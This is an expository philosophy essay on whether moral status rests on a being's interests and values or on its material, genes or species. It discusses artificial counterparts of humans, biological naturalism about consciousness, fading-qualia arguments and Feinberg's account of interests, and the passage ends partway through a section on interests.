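# Does Moral Status Depend on a Being's Interests and Values or on What It Is Made Of?

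## The question and the distinctions it needs

A being has moral status when there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. Nearly everyone agrees that adult humans have it. Philosophers disagree about why they do, and therefore about whether others do too, such as dogs, fish, embryos, patients who will never regain consciousness, and perhaps some machines. Some philosophers say adult humans have moral status because things matter to them, meaning that they want things and can suffer from what happens to them. Others say they have it because of what they are physically, which is living human organisms with human genes and bodies.

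An ordinary adult has both features, so ordinary cases do not show which one moral status depends on. We can separate the features by comparing three beings. The first is Ann, an adult woman. The second has exactly Ann's mind but is made of a different material. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, describe one way to make such a being, which is to replace a small part of a human brain with an artificial part that contributes identically to the person's psychology and leaves her relationships unchanged, then repeat until nothing natural remains. They acknowledge assuming that artificial parts could preserve everything psychological, including conscious experience, which some philosophers deny. The third being is an anencephalic infant, who lacks the higher brain from birth. The infant is alive, and human by descent and genes, but will never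 have an experience.

Ann qualifies whether moral status depends on interests or on human biology, but her counterpart qualifies only on the first view and the infant only on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes accounts on which either a sophisticated mind or membership of the human species is enough for the highest status, so all three would qualify. A stricter view could require both, and then only Ann would qualify.

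### The basic terms

The key phrase in the definition of moral status is "for its own sake". DeGrazia and Millum point out in *Moral Status* that a vandal who destroys a painting may wrong its owner but does not wrong the painting. If dogs have moral status, the harm to a dog is itself a reason not to kick it. Otherwise, kicking it is wrong only because of what that does to someone else. Kant objected to cruelty to animals because it might make people crueller to one another, a reason that protects animals without giving them moral status. The reasons that moral status gives must also hold for every moral agent. A father does something worse in killing his own child than in killing a stranger's because he has an extra duty to his own, but the two children have the same moral status.

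DeGrazia and Millum then propose a narrower formula, on which a being has moral status only if it has interests and other people's obligations towards it rest on those interests. Adopting this as a definition would settle the dispute between interests and composition in advance. The anencephalic infant, which has no interests in their sense, would lack moral status by definition. The looser formula, which uses only the phrase "for its own sake", leaves the question open.

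Full moral status is the highest degree of moral status, and people usually ascribe it to adult humans. It consists mainly of a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or interfering with it in similar ways. Ordinarily, nobody may kill one such being even to save several others. Some philosophers think full moral status also includes strong reasons to help the being and treat it fairly. On a common view, a rabbit has some moral status but less than this, so a medical experiment might be defensible on a rabbit but not on a person. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a collection on the subject, raises the possibility of beings with a higher status than ordinary adult humans, in which case the word "full" would be misleading.

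Utilitarians and their opponents mean somewhat different things by moral status. Utilitarians judge actions by the total good they produce, so for them a being has moral status when its pleasures, pains and other interests must be counted in that total. For non-utilitarians, a being has moral status when there are reasons to act for its sake that come before any such calculation and may conflict with its result. Someone who ignores those reasons without justification wrongs that being in particular. Suppose a painful experiment on one animal would spare many others a worse pain. On the utilitarian understanding, someone who counts the animal's pain at full weight and still approves the experiment has given the animal everything its status requires, but on the non-utilitarian understanding the experiment might still wrong the animal. Some theories, such as DeGrazia and Millum's, combine the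 two views. They count the comparable interests of all sentient beings equally and permit trade-offs among them, but also give some beings rights that block such trade-offs.

An interest is a stake that a being has in something and that events can promote or set back. A dog with an infected tooth has an interest in seeing a vet, even though it knows nothing about infections and would rather stay at home. Theories differ on whether interests require a mind. DeGrazia and Millum think they do, because things can go better or worse for a being only if it has its own point of view. Joel Feinberg's influential account ties interests to wants and aims. But some environmental philosophers think plants and whole ecosystems have an interest in fulfilling their nature.

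Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. A toothache lowers a dog's welfare whether or not anyone notices. Rust damages a car but doesn't lower its welfare, because a car has none.

A preference, or desire, is a state of wanting one thing rather than another. A cat that leaves the cold floor for a warm chair shows a preference, whether or not it has formed an opinion about which is better. On DeGrazia and Millum's account, desiring something also involves a tendency to feel satisfaction when one gets it and frustration when one does not. The first definition leaves open whether there could be preferences without any feeling.

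Valuing something means treating it as worth wanting or caring about, not just being drawn to it. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette more than anything else that evening without thinking it worth having, while she values her health but feels only a weak desire to protect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Gary Watson, distinguishes valuing from wanting by evaluative judgement, which involves thinking of something as good or worthy. It adds that how strongly a person prefers something need not match how much they value it. Philosophers disagree about whether all valuing includes such a judgement.

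Phenomenal consciousness also needs to be distinguished from sentience. A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. It is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, nausea, delight or fear, and the capacity to feel pain alone is enough. A creature that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient.

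Physical composition covers a being's material, genes, species and type of body. Ann differs from her counterpart in material and from a chimpanzee in genes and species, though she and the chimpanzee both have brains made of nerve cells. Species fits this list awkwardly because it depends on a being's descent and its relation to other organisms as well as on what is inside its body. A being's species can also stay the same while its mind changes, as with the "superchimp" imagined by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a chimpanzee that acquires, perhaps through gene editing, the cognitive capacities of a ten-year-old child.

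### Three claims inside one question

To say that moral status depends on a being's interests and values is to run together three claims, which can have different answers.

The entry claim is that having interests is sufficient to give a being moral status, which leaves open whether interests are also necessary. DeGrazia and Millum accept the entry claim and also hold that a being without interests has no moral status. Someone who thinks a forest matters for its own sake but has no interests can accept the entry claim and deny that interests are necessary.

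The treatment claim is that the content of a being's interests settles what treatment others owe it. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer says that concern for children growing up in America requires teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require no more than leaving them with other pigs where there is enough food and room to run. "Settles" here means only that a being's interests determine what would count as treating it well or badly. What an agent should do, considering everyone affected, is a further question. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) points out that someone who knew that animals deserve moral consideration would still not know whether eating meat is wrong, because that also depends on whether animals have rights and on how to weigh their interests against those of others.

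The ranking claim is that the content of a being's values raises or lowers its moral status. If one woman lives to nurse the sick and another lives to humiliate her neighbours, the ranking claim implies that the nurse has higher moral status. It also implies that killing the nurse would wrong her more gravely, even if both women would lose exactly as much by dying.

A person can consistently accept the entry and treatment claims and deny the ranking claim. They might hold that any being with interests has moral status, that what others owe it depends on which interests it has, and that comparable interests count equally whoever has them. On this view, a musician has a stronger claim to protection from noise that damages hearing, and a gardener has a stronger claim to protection from poisoned soil, but neither person matters more than the other. Singer takes this kind of position. He recommends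 different treatment for different beings, but denies that readiness to consider a being's interests should depend "on what they are like or on what abilities they may possess".

This combination can be hard to see when reasons differ in strength. McMahan and Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is a much greater loss for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. If so, there is much stronger reason to save the human than to save a rabbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not by itself show that the human has higher status, since the size of the loss could explain the whole difference. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan calls the view that people and animals share a single moral status "unitarianism", and he allows that unitarians may treat them very differently because different goods are at stake.

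Kagan himself rejects unitarianism. He argues that the features behind moral standing come in degrees, and that people count for more than animals because they have more of these features. Defenders of a threshold view reply that degrees beyond some minimum make no difference. On their view, if the capacity to value gives a being a certain status, then a being that can value only one thing, and only rarely, has that status as fully as anyone. This dispute is about a being's capacities, while the ranking claim is about what it values. The nurse and the bully may be equally good at valuing, so Kagan and a defender of the threshold view could both give them the same status without admiring what the bully cares about.

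### What makes a being matter, and how anyone can tell

The ground of moral status is whatever makes a being matter. Evidence is whatever helps an observer find out that the ground is present. Suppose that sentience is the ground. Nobody can inspect a fish's feelings, so DeGrazia and Millum list three kinds of evidence for them: behaviour, the anatomy of the nervous system, and the function a mental state might have had in evolution. When researchers put a noxious chemical on the lips of fish, the fish showed pain behaviour, and they showed less of it after a dose of morphine. This supports the conclusion that fish feel pain. If sentience is the ground, the fish matters because it feels pain, and its response to morphine is only evidence of that pain.

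Ground and evidence don't always occur together. A completely paralysed patient may be in agony without showing it, and a good actor can show every sign of agony while feeling no pain. Resemblance to human beings can serve as evidence or as a ground. Inferring the fish's pain from its behaviour uses resemblance as evidence, whereas some arguments from similarity treat likeness to beings who already have moral status as a reason for extending that status. An observer may be unsure what the ground is, or sure of the ground but unsure whether this particular fish has it. How to act while in doubt is a separate practical problem, which *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* distinguishes from the question of what status consists in.

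### Two ways for composition to matter

A property is directly relevant to moral status if it changes that status by itself, and indirectly relevant if it does so only by affecting some other property, such as the mind. We can tell which it is by holding the other properties fixed. If two beings had the same mental life and social relationships but differed in status because one was silicon and the other flesh, material would be directly relevant.

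Imagine that Bea and Carl both deny moral status to Ann's artificial counterpart. Bea thinks that silicon cannot support experience. Carl grants that the counterpart thinks and feels exactly as Ann does, but still denies it moral status. Both could say that composition matters, but they would mean different things. Bea's view requires only that it matter indirectly, through its effect on the mind, while Carl's requires that it matter directly.

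Schwitzgebel and Garza take a third position, that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status, and that a being's body or internal architecture can affect it only through these. Their view is broader than one based on interests alone, since relationships such as parenthood or citizenship might also count directly. Composition could still matter a great deal, though indirectly. If moral status depends on sentience, for example, destroying the parts of a brain that support experience changes a being's status by ending its sentience.

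What a being is made of can also affect how we should treat it without affecting its moral status. An animal with gills needs water and one with lungs needs air, so the same act may rescue one and kill the other. A nervous system can also be evidence of a mind, even for someone who gives no moral weight to nerve cells themselves.

The two readings could be refuted in different ways. Showing that silicon can support experience would refute Bea but not Carl, who already accepts that it can. Carl's claim is a moral principle, like the principle that genes or species count in themselves, and only moral argument can support or defeat it.

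## Whether material, genes or species matter in themselves

Carl grants that Ann's artificial counterpart thinks and feels exactly as Ann does, but he still denies it moral status. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, rejects that position. He holds that whether a mind's substrate, the material it runs on, is silicon or biological tissue is morally irrelevant, as long as the difference does not affect functionality or consciousness. He calls the opposite attitude "carbon-chauvinism" and objects to it on the same grounds as racism.

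Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, give a fuller version, which they call the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination. The principle is that two beings that differ only in substrate have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Carl contradicts it because he accepts that Ann and her counterpart meet both conditions but still denies that they have the same moral status. Bea does not contradict it, because she thinks that silicon cannot support experience. If she is right, the counterpart has no conscious experience, so the principle does not apply to it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that their principle does not imply that a digital computer could be conscious, and they allow that substrate matters morally wherever it affects sentience or functionality.

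They add a companion principle that two beings with the same functionality and experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They observe that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned child would have the same status as any other child. If a procedure during gestation caused a fetus to develop without a brain, this would affect the child's moral status, but only because the child would have no mind. A child with the same condition from natural causes would have the same status.

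The strength of the comparison with racism depends on why skin colour is morally irrelevant. Perhaps it is irrelevant because it makes no difference to what a person can think, feel or want. That explanation applies equally to the difference between silicon and carbon. But many people would say that racism is wrong because people of every colour are equally human, which gives no reason to protect a being that is not human. The comparison is therefore unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that moral status depends on being human.

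The principle is also limited to beings that differ only in substrate. It does not cover a human and a chimpanzee, who have the same kind of nerve cells but differ in species. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still deny status to Ann's counterpart because it does not belong to a human family line. The restriction to psychological and social properties, which Schwitzgebel and Garza call the psycho-social view, prevents this by ruling out species and genes as well as material.

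The psycho-social view allows past, future and merely possible properties to count, such as the mind a fetus will have or the pain a brain-injured patient would have felt. It also allows a social relationship to count when neither party is aware of it. The anencephalic infant might therefore have moral status because she is someone's child, or because she would have had a mind if her brain had formed normally. But on this view, her human cells or genes do not give her status by themselves.

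Schwitzgebel and Garza defend the view partly by surveying the alternatives. They find no influential modern secular theory on which two beings could differ in moral status without differing in some psychological or social property. An Aristotelian might say that humans and artificial beings have different natural purposes, but Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that this would matter without psychological or social differences. A theist might say that God gives humans a higher status than artificial beings with identical minds and relationships, and they reply that a god who did so would be morally deficient. The survey supports the view less than it seems to, because several philosophers do ground moral status in species membership. Their theories fit the view only if belonging to a species counts as a social relationship, or if the mind that an impaired person might have had counts as one of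 her psychological properties.

They also appeal to intuitions about vividly described cases, many of them from science fiction. Readers who meet a sentient spaceship or a simulated person in a novel tend to care about how it thinks, what it feels and how it treats others, rather than what it is made of. These cases are good evidence that a being can matter without a human body, but poor evidence about the anencephalic infant. Novelists give their robots rich inner lives, so readers' sympathy for these characters does not show what they would think of a human body with no mind.

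### Replacing a person part by part

Schwitzgebel and Garza also turn the gradual replacement of Ann's brain into an argument, with two premises:

1. Replacing a small part of a being that has rights with an artificial part does not affect its rights, provided that the new part contributes identically to the being's psychology and does not affect relevant social relationships.
2. It is possible to repeat such replacements until a natural human being with rights has become a wholly artificial being with the same rights.

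It follows that an artificial being could have the same rights as a natural human being. Ordinary medicine supports premise 1. Nobody thinks an artificial leg lowers a person's moral status, and it is hard to see why an artificial part in the brain should do so if it does exactly what the original part did.

Carl has to deny premise 1. He might say that moral status depends on being a living human organism, and that Ann is still one after a few replacements but not by the end. He need not name the replacement that makes the difference. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, yet after enough removals the heap is gone, and Carl can say the same about Ann's humanity. His position is then coherent, but it is hard to accept. Ann enters the clinic with full protection against being killed or used in experiments and comes out without it, though she is still afraid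 of dying and still loves the same people. Carl accepts that these feelings are as real as they were before, so he needs to explain why losing nerve cells matters so much when Ann has lost nothing else.

Bea can accept premise 1 and deny premise 2. If silicon cannot support experience, no series of silicon parts could make the same contribution to Ann's psychology, however well the resulting being imitated her.

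A third critic might think that being human is sufficient for full moral status but not necessary. She can agree that Ann keeps her status throughout because of her mind, so she has no dispute with the replacement argument. Her concern is with humans who lack a sophisticated mind, and the argument does not apply to them.

### Membership of a species

The main reason to think that species matters in itself is the moral status of infants and people with severe cognitive impairments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most non-philosophers believe that they have full moral status and that most animals do not. Theories that base moral status on the mind have trouble justifying both beliefs. If full status requires a sophisticated capacity such as Kant's autonomy, the ability to set ends through practical reasoning, then infants lack it. Counting the capacity to develop such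 abilities includes most infants but excludes people whose severe impairments are permanent. Requiring only sentience includes those people too, but it also gives dogs and rabbits full status.

If being human is enough for full moral status, then all humans have it, as is popularly believed. Ronald Dworkin took being human to be sufficient, and Stanley Benn took it to be both necessary and sufficient. Making it necessary would exclude intelligent aliens, so the more plausible version says that a being has full moral status if it either has sophisticated cognitive capacities or is human. However, it is not obvious why a purely psychological condition and a purely biological one should confer the same status.

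The encyclopedia tests the view with an imaginary species of Martians. Ordinary Martians are as intelligent as ordinary humans, but some are severely impaired, as some humans are. An impaired Martian and an impaired human could have the same limited capacities, with neither able to reason, although the ordinary members of both species can. If being human is the second route to full status, the human has full status and the Martian does not, which looks like favouritism. Similarly, if geneticists discovered that the people now living belong to two species, outwardly alike and with the same range of minds, it is hard to believe that anyone would then have less reason to respect members of the other species.

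Defenders can meet the Martian case by widening the view to give full status to every member of a species whose typical members are cognitively sophisticated. The encyclopedia attributes this version to Carl Cohen and John Finnis, and possibly to T. M. Scanlon. The wider view treats the impaired Martian and the impaired human alike while still excluding most animals. It also has a rationale that the narrower view lacks, because both routes to full status now depend on the value of the same capacities. Defenders can say that an individual need not be able to reason to have full status, because the impaired human has missed out on something that belongs to a human life, whereas a dog that cannot reason has missed out on nothing that belongs to a dog's life.

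Whether an animal belongs to a species depends on facts such as its parentage, its DNA and which animals it can mate with, none of which seems to matter morally. The human species seems morally important because its members can typically think and care in sophisticated ways, but an individual can belong to it without being able to do either. It is therefore unclear how belonging to the species could give an individual the moral status that goes with those abilities.

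Suppose McMahan's superchimps, chimpanzees with the cognitive capacities of a ten-year-old child, multiply until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. The typical chimpanzee is now cognitively sophisticated. If moral status depends on what is typical of a being's species, every ordinary chimpanzee gains a higher moral status, although nothing in its own mind, body or life has changed. The encyclopedia adds a variation in which gene therapy and interbreeding turn the superchimps into a separate species, and one of them is born impaired, with exactly the capacities of an ordinary chimpanzee. On the same view, the impaired superchimp has full moral status and the ordinary chimpanzee does not, though the two differ only in how a biologist would classify them.

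A defender can reply that moral status depends on the kind of being an individual is by nature, not on how many members of its species are cognitively sophisticated. Enhancing many chimpanzees would not change the nature of the others. This reply avoids the first absurdity, but it requires an account of what makes an individual a member of a cognitively sophisticated kind, and the encyclopedia argues that any such account faces a dilemma. If the kind includes only beings that could at some time become cognitively sophisticated, it excludes many severely impaired humans. If it also includes beings that never could, membership has to depend on something else, such as having the right genes, and the defender must again explain why that matters.

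### Genes as the basis of moral status

The philosopher S. Matthew Liao accepts that genes are what count. On his account, a being is a rightholder if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the inherited physical code that leads to the capacity to act morally when development goes normally. A being qualifies even if it never develops that capacity, for example because another gene or an injury before birth permanently blocked it. Liao offers this as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so it does not exclude Ann's artificial counterpart.

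This account handles the superchimps better than species membership does. An ordinary chimpanzee gains no moral status when enhanced chimpanzees outnumber it, because its own genes have not changed. If an accident before birth left a superchimp with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee, it would still differ from the ordinary chimpanzee in its genes, not just in its classification. The impaired Martian also qualifies, provided that Martians have hereditary material with the same function. Since the condition does not mention *Homo sapiens*, Liao can deny that he is favouring his own species.

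Liao's view is also the clearest case of a view on which physical composition is directly relevant, because the genes count even if they never make any difference to a mind. The encyclopedia, citing McMahan, objects that genes are not morally relevant in themselves. Imagine two infants who will have the same severely limited experiences, abilities and lifespan. One has the complete genetic basis for moral agency, but an infection before birth prevented it from having its usual effect. The other lacks an essential part of that basis. Under Liao's condition, the first infant is a rightholder, but the second is one only if she qualifies in some other way. Anyone who turned to genes to protect all impaired humans equally should find this result as troubling as the Martian case.

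Liao's defenders could answer that every theory of moral status rests on some claim it cannot justify further. People who base status on sentience cannot give a deeper reason why suffering matters, the defenders could say, so it is unfair to demand one for the basis of moral agency. This reply has some force. But pain, unlike a blocked gene, matters to the creature that has it, which makes it at least intelligible that others should care about it for the creature's sake. People who think that status must come from something that matters to its bearer will find this difference decisive, while committed defenders of the genetic account will say that the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove.

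Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas offer another defence. They argue that we can be confident that all human beings have an equal moral status, higher than any animal's, and that this confidence justifies the belief even if nobody can say what the status rests on. They are right that people can know something without being able to explain it, as people knew that torture was wrong before anyone had a theory of why. But if the belief needs no explanation, it doesn't favour a biological explanation over any other. It would also have to be weighed against other firm convictions, such as that an impaired Martian should not count for less than a human with an identical mind.

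Eva Kittay, who writes on disability and care, thinks that comparisons between people with cognitive disabilities and animals are often inaccurate as well as offensive, and that people who depend on others should have more protection, not less. She also warns that women, racial minorities and disabled people won recognition as equals only after centuries, and that admitting any inequality among humans puts this recognition at risk. Her point about accuracy is important, since many people described as unable to think or care may be able to do both, but it is a claim about their minds. Her historical warning supports a firm rule of treating every human being as having full status, but the encyclopedia distinguishes treating someone as if they had a status from their having it. Such a rule would protect everyone whom future abuses might reach, without settling what any person's status depends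 on.

Some defenders appeal instead to loyalty between members of the same species. But moral status is supposed to give reasons to every moral agent, and a Martian visitor would have no such loyalty to humans. The case for biology's direct relevance therefore rests mostly on the conviction that severely impaired humans matter as much as anyone. That conviction counts heavily against theories that reserve full status for sophisticated thinkers, but it gives much less support to proposals that base status on biology. Those proposals either leave out some of the people they were meant to protect or treat beings with identical minds and prospects differently.

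### Whether experience needs a living body

None of this addresses Bea's doubt about silicon. John Searle gave the classic defence of such doubts. He held that consciousness arises from the brain's particular causal powers, perhaps down to its chemistry, and that a program does not acquire those powers by going through the same steps. By comparison, a computer can model every stage of digestion without digesting anything.

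Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that Searle saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand English or Chinese, and on his view such understanding would require consciousness. He rejected the idea that running the right program would be enough for understanding. His position therefore gives Bea no ground for ruling out consciousness in every possible artificial being, and premise 2 of the replacement argument requires only one that could be conscious.

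In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends the broader claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He calls this view biological naturalism. Its main rival is computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, whatever does the computing. Seth argues that many people assume functionalism without good reason, and that what a brain does may not be separable from what it is, but he does not claim to have refuted functionalism.

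Part of Seth's case concerns what experience is for. He favours the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions are about the state of the body, such as its blood pressure, rather than the outside world, and their main function is to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. Seth connects these bodily predictions with emotion and mood, which feel good or bad in a way that seeing a table does not. If he is right, feelings arise from an organism's efforts to stay alive.

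He then argues that these efforts continue at every lower level, with none at which biology stops mattering. Each nerve cell keeps itself alive, repairs itself and maintains its own boundary, unlike a car factory, which produces cars but not itself. Seth cites research suggesting that some nerve cells fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals inside them. An engineer replacing such a cell with a chip that has no such chemicals would have to decide whether the chip should still produce those signals. If it produced them, it would copy the effects of a need it does not have, and if it didn't, it would no longer match the cell.

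Material can affect function even in silicon. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the designs worked only because of where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Engineers work hard to prevent such dependence in ordinary computers, so that the same software behaves the same way on any machine, but nothing required evolution to prevent it in brains.

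These considerations make it less safe to assume that silicon could do everything nerve cells do, but they do not show that experience depends on the difference. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) makes the functionalist's point that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. Seth's evidence would count strongly against a silicon mind only if the functions that silicon fails to reproduce matter for consciousness, and nobody has yet identified which functions do.

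Ned Block, a philosopher who has long argued that consciousness involves more than function, thinks this leaves the question open. His paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* relies on the distinction between a role and the mechanism that fills it. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck. In a wine glass, the bonds between molecules fill that role, and in a dry biscuit something else does. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block argues that many theories of consciousness cover only the brain's computational roles and overlook the possibility that the underlying biological mechanisms are necessary too. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the evidence in similar terms. In humans, consciousness occurs with certain roles and certain biological mechanisms together, so human cases cannot show whether it depends on the roles, the mechanisms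 or both.

Functionalists object that Block's alternative isn't specific enough. *Does consciousness require biology?* endorses the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question about where the mechanism is. If some process below the level of computation produces experience, Block should be able to say what it does and how anyone would recognise it. The post adds that whatever fills one role will also have a role of its own. For example, ions crossing a cell membrane fill the role of carrying a signal, but we can also describe what the ions do in terms of causes and effects, and then ask whether something else could do the same. This reply gives Block a reason to be more specific, but it doesn't show that we can describe every level this way without leaving out something that experience requires.

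Another response is to accept the connection with life and ask what life consists in. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests that the relevant features of living things, such as maintaining oneself as a distinct individual, might be describable in terms of information. An artificial system might then have them without any biological tissue. Seth allows for something like this, since he accepts that life need not be based on carbon and says that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

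### The fading-qualia argument

The best-known argument for the functionalist side also uses gradual replacement, but its conclusion is about experience, not rights. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that a system's functional organisation fully determines its qualia, the felt qualities of conscious experience, such as the way red looks. He uses "functional organisation" to mean the pattern of causes and effects among a system's inputs, outputs and internal parts, described finely enough to include everything that bears on behaviour. If he is right, a silicon copy of Ann with the same organisation would have exactly the experiences she has.

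In the thought experiment, surgeons replace Ann's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the cells did. The argument starts by assuming the opposite of its conclusion, that the being at the end has no experiences. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) distinguishes three possibilities: her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or persist. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single cell would take her from a full inner life to none, which seems incredible. So if her consciousness disappears, it presumably fades.

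Suppose that halfway through, Ann looks at a ripe tomato and her experience of red has become faint. Her functional organisation is unchanged, so she still says, and sincerely judges, that the tomato looks as bright as ever. She is alert, rational and attentive, yet she is badly wrong about her own experience, and reflection could not correct her. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that such a person could exist. If her experience neither vanishes suddenly nor fades, it must persist, and the fully silicon Ann is conscious.

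Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument extends this to beings that have experiences of a different kind. Suppose the silicon copy would see blue where Ann sees red. Surgeons could install a silicon circuit alongside part of her brain and switch control back and forth between the two. To her, the tomato would change from red to blue and back, but she would never notice, because her functional organisation would stay the same. Chalmers finds this as hard to believe as the fading.

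Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the biological material, then something happens to it as the material disappears, and Seth adds that a person's experience could change without her experiencing the change. Ann's testimony cannot settle the matter, because the chips would make her insist that she was still conscious even if she were not. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* sharpens the difficulty by imagining a patient who supports integrated information theory, which implies that consciousness fades during such a replacement. After the operation he still insists that he is conscious. A functionalist will believe him, but those who share his theory will say that the chips are reproducing his habits of speech.

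Other critics deny that the operation is possible. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living parts with non-living ones will inevitably change how the system works inside and how it behaves, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and precise timing all influence what nerve cells do. If Ann's behaviour changes, we don't have to explain how her experience could fade while her reports stay the same. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Chalmers could reply that we may still learn what consciousness depends on by imagining an operation nobody can perform. But Seth thinks that imagining something the laws of nature may rule out is a poor guide to the world we live in.

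Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, grants that the operation is possible and resists the argument on other grounds. He assumes that consciousness has a vague boundary, so some systems are neither clearly conscious nor clearly not conscious. He also assumes that the brain activity behind consciousness is holistic, meaning that its parts do not each contribute a separate portion of experience. Ann might then go from being conscious to a stage where there is no fact about whether she is conscious, and then to not being conscious, without ever having a definite but faded experience that she misjudges. Mogensen considers the assumption about holism the weakest point in his reply. He concludes only that the argument has important weaknesses and that we should be less confident that systems made very differently from us could be conscious.

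Chalmers and Seth may disagree less than they seem to. Chalmers's conclusion concerns systems with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain. Mogensen notes that this is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only nerve cells and similar materials to have that organisation. In that case, organisation would determine experience, as Chalmers says, but silicon machines would still have none.

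### What biological naturalism would mean for moral status

Even if Seth is right that only living things are conscious, nothing about moral status follows without a moral premise. Bea's complete argument would be that only living systems have experiences, that Ann's silicon counterpart is not a living system, and that a being without experiences has no moral status. Only the last premise is a moral one, and it is about experience rather than biology. Someone who rejected it could accept everything Seth says about consciousness and still think that the counterpart has moral status.

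We can check this by changing the biology while keeping the experience the same. A living creature from another planet could have no carbon in its body and still feel pain when injured. Seth's view allows for such a creature, and Bea would have no reason to deny that its pain matters. Species makes no difference to her argument either, since a pig and a person are equally alive. Biological naturalism also doesn't give the anencephalic infant moral status. On this view, being alive is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and the infant has no experiences. Someone who wants to ground her status in her living human body needs a separate moral argument.

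The same holds for arguments much more hostile to machines than Seth's. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the idea that consciousness is independent of its substrate. It proposes that a conscious subject needs a physical boundary that it produces and maintains for itself, and that a computer has none because it is continuous with its hardware and the power grid. Its case against the machine is that there is no subject to harm. In principle, a system made of unfamiliar materials could meet the requirement by maintaining such a boundary.

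Biological naturalism therefore conflicts with Carl's view as much as with functionalism. A biological naturalist thinks that the counterpart feels nothing, but can agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that if it felt what Ann feels and functioned as she does, its material would not matter. How much biology matters to moral status then depends on how much experience matters. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a being without experiences could still be a person if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. If they are right, such a being could be a person even if biological naturalism is true.

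## What it takes to have an interest

If moral status depends on interests, a being's composition can still matter by affecting whether it has interests. People say oil is good for an engine and rain is good for a maple. Few think the engine has interests, but people disagree about whether the maple does. Accounts of interests differ mainly over whether having interests requires a mind and, if so, what kind.

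### Feinberg's interest principle

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, asked what kinds of beings could have rights. He was answering the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who held that animals cannot have rights because nobody can represent them. To represent someone is to represent their interests, McCloskey argued, and animals have none. Feinberg agreed that rights require interests but thought that many animals have them. His argument has four premises:

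1. A being can have rights only if others can represent it and it can benefit in its own person.
2. Nobody can represent or benefit a being that has no interests.
3. Interests consist of desires and aims.
4. Mere things, such as rocks and buildings, have no desires or aims.

It follows that mere things cannot have rights.

A being can have a representative without understanding what the representative does. A baby cannot instruct a lawyer, but a trustee can go to court for it. Feinberg thinks a dog that inherits money can be represented in the same way, so if the trustee embezzles the money, someone else can press the dog's claim. A caretaker at the Taj Mahal, by contrast, keeps the building in repair for the people who admire it, and they are the ones who lose if she neglects it.

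Under Feinberg's interest principle, a being can have rights if and only if it has, or can have, interests. The principle covers infants and future generations because they can have interests later, and we can damage those interests now. The principle alone does not show that dogs actually have rights, so Feinberg adds the moral premise that we owe dogs decent treatment for their own sake.

The principle is about rights, but the argument's point about benefit also applies to moral status. It covers anything we should treat well for its own sake, unless something such as a forest can matter for its own sake without having interests. The point about representation applies only to rights.

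Premise 3 is the most disputed. When Feinberg first lists what mere things lack, he includes "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments" along with wishes and hopes. A tree has a direction of growth, so by that list it could have interests. When he discusses trees, however, he adds that interests require at least rudimentary cognition. His reason is that desires involve beliefs. A cat wants to get into the kitchen because it expects to find food there. A creature driven towards something with no idea what it was would have an urge, but not what we normally mean by a desire. Trees have no beliefs, so on this account they have no desires and therefore no interests. (Michael Tooley used a similar link between rights and desires to argue that a right to life requires self-awareness.)

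This requirement fits newborns badly, since they may not have any beliefs yet. Feinberg grants that a newborn's capacity for pain may be enough to give it an interest. If so, some interests do not depend on beliefs, and the capacity to feel seems a better minimum than the capacity to believe. He also accepts that a patient whose brain damage has permanently ended all awareness no longer has interests, except perhaps in the fulfilment of wishes she expressed earlier. The anencephalic infant never had any wishes, so on Feinberg's account doctors who keep her alive cannot be doing it for her sake, though they may have other good reasons.

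### Taking an interest and having one

The word "interest" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Utilitarianism and Interests* distinguishes what is "in one's interests" from what one is "interested in". For example, seeing a vet is in the interests of the dog with the infected tooth, even though the dog isn't interested in seeing one.

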